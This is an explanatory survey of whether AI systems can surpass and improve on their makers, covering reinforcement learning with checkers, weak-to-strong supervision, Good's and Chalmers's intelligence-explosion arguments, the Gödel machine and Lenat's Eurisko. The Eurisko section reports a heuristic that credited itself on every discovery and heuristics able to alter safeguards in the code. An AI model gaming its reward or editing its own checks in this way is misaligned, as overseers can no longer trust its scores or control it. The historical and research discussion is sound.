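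*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured this on mathematical word problems. A small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, produced a correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts and to 98.44% within 10,000. But when the experimenters chose among the answers by majority vote or by another model's score, the results stopped improving at around 100 attempts, because these methods missed the additional correct answers that further attempts produced.

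The checker can even make up for the teachers' lack of expertise. *The AI That Taught Itself* (Gruet, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Southern California with Idris, a programming language so obscure that neither researcher could write it or tell whether a program in it was correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 22 of 56 exercises (39%) without help. Giving it manuals and reference guides raised this to just over 60%. The researchers then passed on the error messages from the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and let the model retry each exercise up to 20 times, which raised the share solved to 96%.

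Bhaskar Krishnamachari, the professor involved, concluded that AI tools can now "transcend their initial training". In a sense they can, but the model kept nothing from one exercise to the next, so it was no better at Idris afterwards. For the improvement to last, developers have to train the model on the results of the search.

They do this with reinforcement learning. The model makes a batch of attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and the training code makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. If this raises the chance of success on one attempt from 1% to 20%, the model can solve the problem in a few attempts, and the same amount of search can go towards harder problems. Samuel's program improved in a similar way. It used a slow look-ahead to improve its quick judgement, then used that better judgement when looking ahead again.

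### Whether such training adds new abilities

Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from this training beyond reliability. They compare a trained model with its base model and count a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. With one attempt each, the trained model usually solves more problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that the base model catches up when k is large. On this account, training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

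Training can even reduce the number of problems a model is able to solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of its attempts and another on 2%. With 300 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies such losses and argues that they occur mainly on problems the base model solved only occasionally.

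Problems that the model never solves present a different difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if every attempt fails, none earns a reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. Yet these are the problems for which it most needs new methods. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can take a model past this point.

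*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the usual training already creates new abilities, because a model that becomes better at simple steps can combine them into solutions that it never produced before. For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right half the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it completes them about 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it produced the complete solution so rarely that the solution would probably not have appeared in a few hundred attempts.

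The disagreement is therefore partly about how many attempts to allow before calling an ability absent, since even random typing would eventually produce a proof. Whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable matters less for whether a model can surpass its makers than for how long it can keep improving. If a model finds a solution that no person had found, that solution is still beyond what its makers could do, even if the base model would have found it once in a million attempts. But a model that only becomes more reliable at what it can already do will eventually have nothing left to gain.

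### Learning without human examples

Games were the first field in which machines far surpassed people without studying human play. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. It started with random moves and played millions of games against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search used those suggestions to look ahead. The training code then adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves the search had rated highest and its estimates came closer to the actual results. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

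The learning cycle was like that of Samuel's program, with two important differences. The network learned its own features, so nobody had to supply a list or specify what expert players saw in a position, which Samuel had tried and failed to do for his program. The final result of each game also corrected the network's evaluation of positions directly. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, applied the method to chess and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess engine.

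Mathematics also has fixed rules, but someone has to supply the problems. To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million problems. A second model practised on them using the AlphaZero method. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it received a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. Even a mistranslated problem can be useful practice, because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written.

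AlphaProof also trains while it is trying to solve an especially hard problem. It generates variants of the problem, practises on those, and then returns to the original. This gives it easier, related problems to learn from when all direct attempts fail. In 2024 it performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The next step was to let models set their own problems from the start. In a 2025 system called Absolute Zero, a single model invents small programming puzzles and tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output or find an input that produces a given output. A computer then runs the code to check the answer. The model earns a reward for inventing puzzles that it can solve only some of the time, because it learns little from those it always or never solves.

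R-Zero, from the same year, splits the work between two copies of a model. One sets mathematical questions and the other, the solver, answers them. No program checks the answers, so the system takes a vote among the solver's attempts and treats the most common answer as correct. As the questions became harder, the most common answer was wrong more often, and the solver increasingly trained on its own mistakes. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because running the code gives the right answer however hard the puzzle is, but it can only set puzzles that running code can settle.

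Both systems started from models that had already learned from human text, so they trained without human examples only in this last stage. As with self-play, the problems a system makes for itself may not resemble the ones people care about.

### Learning more than a weak teacher knows

In all these cases except R-Zero, something reliable judged the learner's work. It is less obvious that a learner could surpass a teacher who often gives it wrong answers. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), using a small model in place of a fallible human teacher. They trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and compared it with the same large model trained on correct labels.

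Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose a teacher scores 60%, a student trained on the teacher's labels scores 78%, and the same student trained on correct labels would score 90%. The student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the teacher's score and its own potential score, or 60% of the gap. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of the gap.

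The students regularly outperformed their teachers. One training method encouraged the student to favor its own confident answers over the teacher's. With this method, GPT-4 learned from a model at about GPT-2's level and came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Students trained in the ordinary way to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

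This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the labels were not the student's only source of information. Pre-training had already taught it a great deal about language and the world. The labels mostly showed it which part of this knowledge the task required, and even labels with many errors can do that. Similarly, if a teacher makes many mistakes when explaining which sentences are grammatical, a pupil who speaks the language well may understand what the teacher means and ignore the mistakes.

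The method works less well when the student can learn the teacher's errors too. Errors with a pattern are easier to learn than random ones, and a student that would have made the same mistakes anyway has no basis for rejecting them. Later research supports this. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that a weak model supervises a strong one less effectively when their outputs are similar. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

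A weak teacher who marks answers can also misjudge the learner. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models by comparing their answers with the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted errors they shared, and underrated stronger models because they gave no credit for correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. Human examiners who rely on their own answers would make the same mistakes, so they could fail to notice that a learner had surpassed them, or could train it to repeat their errors.

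### Problems that people had not solved

Competition problems are a limited test of the view, because somebody already knows the answers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists AI results from the December 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard exam for North American undergraduates. One system solved 11 of the 12 problems and two others solved all 12, with proofs checked by Lean. Very few of the people who built these systems could have done as well, but the people who set the exam could.

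Open problems are a better test, because no teacher has a solution to show the model. The same paper reports that two systems, Aristotle and AxiomProver, have each formalised in Lean solutions to previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 goes much further, since it answered a question about one of the best-known equations in physics.

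People still contribute to some of this work. A system called Numina-Lean-Agent worked with two human experts to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a known result. In another project, one mathematician guided an AI system for ten days while it formalised a result in mathematical physics. Formalising a theorem that people have already proved is also different from finding a new proof, though both require long chains of reasoning without a mistake.

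Critics can reply that the most impressive cases are all tasks where a program can verify the results. In checkers, Go, programming exercises and formal mathematics, a program can test results quickly and almost without error, so a machine can make a huge number of attempts and keep only what works. Most human work can't be tested this way. No program can determine whether a manager handled a dispute well or whether a line of research was worth starting. A machine might therefore surpass its makers at every task with a reliable test and remain mediocre at the rest. The evidence on repeated attempts gives this objection some support, since the same model that kept improving when its answers were selected by a perfect test stopped improving when they were selected by other methods.

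Supporters of the view have a reasonable answer to part of the objection, which is that tasks can be partly verifiable. Krishnamachari suggests that a model designing buildings could learn from a program that reports when a structure is unsafe or too expensive. The program could not test whether anyone would want to live there, but it would still help the model improve at much of an architect's work. Forecasts and experiments can also be checked, although the results may take months to arrive. And when a model gets better at the checkable steps of a job, it may complete whole jobs that it used to fail, as in the example of the ten-step solution.

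When nobody can check the work even in part, a model can still surpass its teachers through averaging or by learning from weak teachers. Averaging can make a model better than any one of the people it learned from, but cannot correct mistakes that most of them make. Weak teachers can bring out knowledge they lack, but the poor result on predicting people's preferences suggests this is least dependable where human judgement is the only standard. The case for machines surpassing their makers is therefore strongest in fields where work can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, which also make up much of AI developers' work.

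## The view that software can improve itself because it can read its own code

AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person, but it never changed the learning procedure its developers had written. Some people think that software can also improve the procedure it learns by. A program is text, so a program that is good enough at programming can rewrite its own code. It could improve the procedure that gave it its abilities, then use its better abilities to improve the procedure again.

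### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes the central passage and adds the fourth step below, which Good did not write out.

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can far surpass any person at any intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
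3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine.
5. So it can design a machine better than itself, which can do the same in turn, and so on.

The first four steps support one round of improvement. Further rounds need more support, because the second machine's maker is itself a machine, and those steps only cover how machines compare with people. The second machine might be better than the first at mathematics but no better at designing minds.

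In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good had described how the process might start. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

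### Chalmers's version

Chalmers's version of the argument is stricter. He calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ if it exceeds that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The argument is as follows, with its main assumption stated as a separate premise.

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is such AI, there will be AI+.
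3. A gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.
4. So if there is AI+, a series of ever better successors will lead to AI++.
5. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers calls premise 3 the proportionality thesis and considers it the "most crucial assumption". He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later stage. He also makes every stage conditional on the systems using their abilities, which a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest could prevent.

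For the first premise, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Some methods are easy to extend, meaning a better version of the method gives a more intelligent result. Sexual reproduction is not one of them, because doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into software has the same drawback, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is easier to extend, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

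Much depends on the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first system. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within AI itself. The thesis would also fail if there were an upper limit to intelligence not far above the human level, or if more intelligent systems were not better designers.

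He defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The example shows that a little extra ability can make a great difference to what someone invents. But the thesis requires inventions that are themselves better inventors, and Turing's computers were not.

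Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only one ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. His example is programming, which present AI is particularly good at. An explosion in programming ability might not bring other abilities with it, such as skill at science or at making peace. Chalmers answers that a great programmer might not need these skills if it could build other systems that had them.

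He thinks that if an explosion does not happen, the most likely reason is that someone, possibly the machine itself, does not want it. Good had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, and that self-improvement is therefore less likely than most people assume.

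### Seed AI and self-modelling systems

LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines "seed AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its source code without human help. Such an AI might start with very little intelligence and become more intelligent than people over many rounds. Neither Good nor Chalmers requires a machine to edit its own program.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with human progress. People have accumulated knowledge faster and faster, because what they already know helps them learn more, but human brains have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. A program that rewrites itself could improve its ability to learn as well as its knowledge.

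Software has practical advantages over people in improving itself. A program can record every step it takes and find the one that went wrong, whereas a person who makes a bad decision cannot look up which neurons were responsible. A program can also copy itself, change one line in the copy, run both versions on the same problems and delete the worse one, which nobody can do with a brain. A bad change to the copy leaves the original unharmed.

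The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, added that people are bad at programming. By a standard formula, a million-line program takes about 5,600 person-months to write, or roughly nine lines per programmer per day. In one of his own projects, fifteen researchers and students examined about 30 lines of code over six months before anyone noticed that a rare sequence of events could make it fail.

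Omohundro wanted software that could improve itself. It would have formal models of its program, its programming language, the logic it reasoned with and the hardware it ran on. It would monitor itself as it ran, reason about possible changes and be able to change any part of itself. He said no such system existed yet, but that he knew of at least five groups working on one.

A simple economic rule would guide the changes. Suppose two parts of a program share a fixed amount of memory, and moving one megabyte from the second part to the first would save the first three seconds and slow the second by one. The system should move the megabyte, and keep going until a further transfer would save no time overall. The same rule determines how long the system should plan improvements. At some point acting is worth more than further planning, so the system does not reason about its own reasoning indefinitely.

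Omohundro's scheme requires an exact statement of the problem. A programmer can write one in a few lines for sorting a list, but nobody has written one for being a good scientist.

A program that can read its own code may still improve only once. A compiler can make itself faster by compiling its own source code, but if it compiles the same code again, it applies the same rules and produces the same program, only sooner. Yudkowsky's test was whether each improvement reveals enough new improvements to reach the next one. He did not expect a simple program to pass, and thought a system would need considerable intelligence before rewriting itself did much good.

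Copying may also help less than it seems to. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that compounding improvement needs variety, whereas today's AI agents are many instances of one trained model. A thousand copies can test a thousand changes at once, but if they reason alike, many of those changes will be the same.

### Simon's watchmakers

Programs are easier to edit if they consist of separate modules. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he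 loses only his work on the current subassembly.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Let E(k) be the average number of steps needed to put k parts together. The watchmaker must first join k − 1 parts and then add one more, which works 99% of the time. Otherwise he starts again from nothing. Therefore

E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / 0.99

and since E(0) = 0,

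E(k) = 100 × (1/0.99ᵏ − 1)

For Tempus, k is 1,000, so a watch takes about 2,316,257 steps. Hora makes 111 assemblies of ten (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself). Each takes about 10.6 steps, so a watch takes him about 1,174 steps, making him about 1,973 times as fast as Tempus.

Simon's own answer was about 4,000. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of notes for an MIT course, traces the mistake to one of the three ratios that Simon multiplied together. He compared the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per assembly. Correcting this halves the advantage but doesn't change Simon's point.

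The same reasoning applies to a program that edits itself. Suppose it rewrites 1,000 functions, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a fault. If it tests nothing until the end, the new version has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of having no faults. If it tests each function as it goes, and the tests catch every fault, it will need about 1,010 rewrites.

Modules also make good changes easier to find. A program with ten modules and ten candidate versions of each can test them separately in 100 trials. But if the best version of each module depends on all the others, there are ten billion combinations to consider.

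Real modules usually interact to some extent. Suppose a program scores 60. A new way of storing its notes lowers the score to 55, because the old search tool cannot read them properly. A new search tool also lowers it to 55, because it is designed for the new notes. Together they raise it to 75. A system that changes one module at a time and keeps only improvements will reject both and stay at 60. Two changes that each pass their own tests can also fail together.

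Chalmers considers this kind of trap on a larger scale, where no small step from the present design leads to a better one. He thinks a designer can often escape by "hill-leaping", which means recognising a promising design some distance away and going straight to it. Here understanding code matters more than being able to edit it. Blind trial and error would have to make both changes at once by chance, but a programmer who reads the two modules can see that the changes belong together.

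Modularity also has drawbacks. Saltzer points out in his notes that a division into parts can rule out a function the system needs, and that the right division is hard to find among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. A program may have to redraw the module boundaries its human programmers chose before it can improve much further, and then it can no longer test one part at a time.

### What a program can learn from its own text

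It may seem impossible for a program to contain a complete description of itself, since the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. A short instruction in English shows how to avoid this:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, because the same words are used twice, once as an instruction and once as text to copy.

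Kleene's second recursion theorem, from mathematical logic, generalises the trick. Take any computable procedure f that receives the text of a program and an input x. There is always a program e that carries out this procedure on its own text:

e(x) = f(e, x)

A programmer can therefore include the instruction "obtain your own text and do the following with it" in any program. In practice, most programs can open the file that contains them. The theorem shows that even a program with no access to its file can obtain its own text, and that nothing about self-reference prevents this.

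Reading a program's code doesn't always reveal what the program will do. According to Rice's theorem, no general method can take the text of any program and decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, if a checker could tell, for every program, whether it always returns the square of its input, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever stops running. We could write a program Q that first runs P, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. Q always returns the square of its input exactly when P stops, so checking Q would reveal whether P stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

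*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for self-improvement: no general method can decide whether a change makes a program better.

These results do not rule out self-improvement, because a system needs only to find some good changes that it can check, without judging every possible change. People prove facts about particular programs all the time, and anyone can learn how many of 1,000 test problems a program solves in an hour by running it for an hour. Because of Rice's theorem, any system that accepts only changes it can prove to be good will sometimes reject a good one. Tests can also miss faults, so a system that relies on them will sometimes accept a bad change.

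### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

1. Its designers give it an initial program for acting in the world, which may be crude, and a utility function, a formula for the total reward that it can expect over the rest of its life.
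2. They supply axioms that describe its hardware, what they know of its environment, and its own initial software.
3. A proof searcher, which is part of that software, works through possible proofs while the rest of the program gets on with its tasks.
4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching now to some particular new program would bring more expected utility than keeping the current program and searching further.
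5. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

The switching rule compares switching now with continuing to search. Suppose the current program would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed, and the searcher finds a replacement that would earn 110. The machine still waits if continuing to search is worth 125 because it would probably turn up something much better. A proof that switching beats continuing therefore already accounts for any later discoveries, which let Schmidhuber show that every switch is the best available choice, given the axioms and the utility function. The rule also removes the need for a second program to improve the improver and a third to improve the second, because one proof covers all the levels.

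The design is impractical, partly because blind search through proofs is far too slow. If each line of a proof allows ten possible next lines, there are 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs of fifty lines. Omohundro describes a related algorithm by Marcus Hutter that divides its time between solving a problem and searching for a proof that some other method is faster. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible method. But those problems can be far larger than any that anyone needs to solve, because the algorithm has to find the proof first.

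This obstacle has shrunk. AI systems no longer search for proofs blindly, and Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. Stating the theorem that a Gödel machine would have to prove is harder. To show that a new program will earn more reward, the machine needs axioms that describe how the world will respond to that program, and if those axioms are false, the proof is worthless. Whether a new training method helps a system that learns from data usually depends on the data, and developers find out by training a model.

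Gödel's own work sets a further limit, because in any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. These may include statements that a particular rewrite would be useful, and the machine could never make those rewrites. It would also have to decide whether to trust proofs by a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

Chalmers noted in 2010 that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine. Recent programs that edit their own code, including some named after it, rely on test scores instead of proofs.

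### Abilities that nobody wrote

The main modern objection is that source code no longer contains most of what determines an AI's abilities. An AI that read Karpathy's 200 lines would learn how to adjust weights, but not how any particular model translates French or recognises a joke, because those abilities are in the weights, which are set by training rather than written by programmers.

Kleene's theorem applies to weights as well as code, so a system can have a complete copy of its own weights. Changing the weights by trial and error would be extremely slow. A small model has about a billion of them, so trying a single change to each would take 32 years at one second per test. Training avoids this by calculating, for all the weights at once, how each should change to reduce an error. This works very well without dividing the network into modules, but it may be hard to tell what any one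 weight in the resulting network is for.

An AI might still be able to read its own network. The objection is weaker if most neurons have one main function, because the AI could study them to make something like a parts list. But examining neurons one at a time will reveal little if a single neuron often mixes unrelated concepts.

A list of what each neuron does would not show how the neurons work together, though. If an ability depends on 20 neurons, and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is about 12%. Even if they all do, other abilities may use the same neurons, so an edit that improves one ability can damage another. Knowing a neuron's job also doesn't reveal which change to its weights would make the model more intelligent. Readable neurons would help more with finding a fault or a stored fact than with designing a better model.

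Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a system must understand itself to some degree before it can keep improving without help. They take the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s considered how a machine could build a copy of itself. He concluded that machines below a "critical size" can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. A machine that reproduces itself also needs two parts, a working body and a description of it.

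For Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, the corresponding threshold for self-improvement is introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the simulation to choose changes. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models, which can monitor some of their own behaviour. They suggest that the obstacles include a model's incomplete access to its own weights and the limited number of steps in which it computes each piece of output. They accept that this is a judgement about current designs and does not follow from Kleene's theorem, and they have no single measure for when a system crosses the threshold.

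This argument is most convincing for a model on its own. An agent with access to its weights, its training code and spare chips could run a copy of itself, change the copy and compare the results, though the model cannot do this while producing an answer. A system can also improve without a description of itself, since human brains evolved from much simpler ones through a process that involved no understanding of either. Introspection would make the search for improvements much more efficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary.

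The weights objection therefore weakens seed AI and Omohundro's proposal most, because both rely on a program that understands its own workings in detail. It weakens Good's argument much less. Good expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and his argument required only that the machine learn how people had built it and then design a better one. A language model can already learn how it was built, because the code that trains language models is short, modular and written by people or by other models. It can change this code without knowing what any neuron does, just as Turing's teacher could educate a child machine without knowing what went on inside it.

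This route loses much of the speed that made self-editing software attractive. A developer can often test a change to an ordinary program within seconds. Testing a change to the training code requires training a model, which takes weeks or months for a leading system. Researchers save time by testing changes on small models first, but some changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

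## The view that self-improvement soon stops

Sceptics point out that programmers have tried to build self-improving software since the 1950s, and that for half a century every such program stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that many researchers in AI and cognitive science had concluded that no machine could keep improving itself without limit. They called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

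Hall accepted that many programs had such a limit, but asked whether every possible program must have one. Sceptics most often mentioned AM and Eurisko, both by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall found this ironic, because these two had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

### AM

In *AM*, Lenat (1976) treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. He gave the program about 100 simple concepts and 243 heuristics, but no particular result to find.

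When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one of AM's heuristics made a new concept out of the overlap. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how this led to the prime numbers. AM found that some factorisations were pairs, made a concept of those, and looked at which numbers they came from. Another heuristic then restricted addition to primes. The sums were the even numbers, so AM proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

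AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program and made new concepts by editing these programs. For example, it could generalise "set of sets" by replacing "set" with "list", which gave a program that recognised lists of lists. This worked well while the definitions were a couple of lines long. But as AM built new concepts on old ones, the definitions grew to half a page, and its edits seldom produced anything useful.

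Length matters so much because the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with it. A language with 20 symbols has only 8,000 expressions of three symbols, so a program can try them all, but it has about 10 trillion expressions of ten symbols.

### Eurisko

Lenat first thought that AM had stalled because it could not discover new heuristics for the areas of mathematics it reached. In his next program, Eurisko, he therefore treated each heuristic as a concept like any other, so that heuristics could rewrite heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes what happened to a heuristic called H12.

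1. H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had.
2. A third heuristic found that H12 applied only if several conditions all held. It replaced the "and" between them with "or".
3. The new version appeared to be relevant much more often, but on closer inspection it was relevant no more often than before.
4. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.
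5. Since most of these were probably wrong or too extreme, Eurisko followed each only some of the time and kept records of the results. Two survived, one of them in a modified form.

In early versions, such rewriting nearly always produced useless heuristics. Each heuristic was two large blocks of Lisp, one for its conditions and one for its actions, some longer than a page. Lenat gradually divided them into dozens of labelled parts, which reduced the average block from 60 lines to 3. After that, a high proportion of the edits produced valid heuristics.

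Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament of the war game Traveller, where each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat had never played the game. Eurisko varied its designs, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most players entered about 20 huge ships. Eurisko entered 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost 15 ships and destroyed 5, which left it ahead by 81 to 15. It won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

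Many of its discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat also intervened after about every 12 hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%.

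Eurisko did less well at improving itself. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. These included 11 useful heuristics and 7 new kinds of part for describing concepts, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. It could also edit some of its own code, and once replaced a slow test of whether two items had the same contents with a fast test of whether they were the same object. Such changes occasionally helped, but most introduced bugs, as did every change to the code that controlled what it did next.

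One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon scored 999 out of 1,000. Lenat could not see why until he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This early case of reward hacking was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any safeguard that Lenat put in the code. He finally moved a small part of the program to where they could not change it. In another run, Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics as worthless, but it was itself one of the first that it deleted.

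### Why the programs stalled

Lenat changed his mind about the cause. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) emphasised how the programs represented their concepts. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical idea. Lisp is not closely related to heuristics, so Lenat had to design a new way of writing them. On this account, a discovery program needs to keep revising its language so that its latest ideas stay short enough to edit.

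Haase, who rebuilt parts of both programs, also found that some of AM's heuristics produced concepts that the same heuristics could not use. One of them turned lists of equal length into identical rows of tokens, which Lenat named "numbers". This let AM explore arithmetic, but the heuristic worked only on certain kinds of list structure, which the tokens lacked, so AM never used it again. A program that combines 100 concepts in pairs gets 10,000 new ones, and it can go no further unless it can combine those too. The next round then offers about 100 million pairs, and the program needs very good heuristics to choose among them.

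By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he and Edward Feigenbaum argued that AM and Eurisko had enough methods but knew too little to begin with. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees to spread. They expected learning to accelerate once a program had enough general knowledge, which they thought people would have to enter by hand. Lenat was already leading a project, Cyc, to do this. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he expected Cyc to take over most of its own learning around the end of 1994. It never did, although his team went on adding to it for decades.

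Nobody had tested these explanations properly. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, pointed out that more than ten years after AM, researchers still did not know why it had worked. He suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts happened to produce many interesting ones, and that the heuristics, Lisp and general knowledge mattered little. In support, he cited a student's program that had rediscovered addition, multiplication, logarithms and other operations by brute force.

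This uncertainty weakens the historical argument. AM and Eurisko stalled, but if the cause was their representation or their lack of knowledge, a program without that defect might go further.

### Hall's case against unlimited self-improvement

Hall used the word "universality" for the hypothetical level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. This is more than human-level intelligence, since people might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, without any of them being able to build something more intelligent. Greater speed is not enough either, since a faster program may only reach the same limit sooner.

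His first argument against universality was that no animal has it. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee, however long they work at it. Nor does any person's intelligence grow exponentially. People learn fastest in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world.

The second argument was AI's record. AM and Eurisko belonged to a long series of attempts that began with John McCarthy's Advice Taker, a 1958 proposal for a program that would learn from experience as well as people do. Hall found that the systems either learned from experience but only within a field chosen in advance, or were more general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

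The third argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to go beyond the examples it has seen. Suppose a learner has to discover a rule that gives yes or no for every combination of five switches. There are 32 combinations and about 4.3 billion possible rules. A learner with no bias can see 31 of the answers and still be unable to predict the last, because one of the two remaining rules gives yes and the other gives no. A learner that assumes only one switch matters has just ten possible rules and can identify the right one from four well-chosen examples. But it can never learn the rule "yes if at least three switches are on". Fast learning therefore requires a strong bias, which restricts what the learner can learn. Critics conclude that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited.

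### Hall's case for universal learning

On the other side, Hall began with a method of prediction by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the data so far, and the weight of an n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Solomonoff proved that this method will eventually pick up any regularity that a computer could generate. The method favours short programs but excludes none, so enough evidence can always overcome the bias. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. Hall concluded that there can be no proof that learning must stop at some fixed level. His argument does not show that the approximations are practical to compute, since there are already about a thousand trillion programs of 50 bits.

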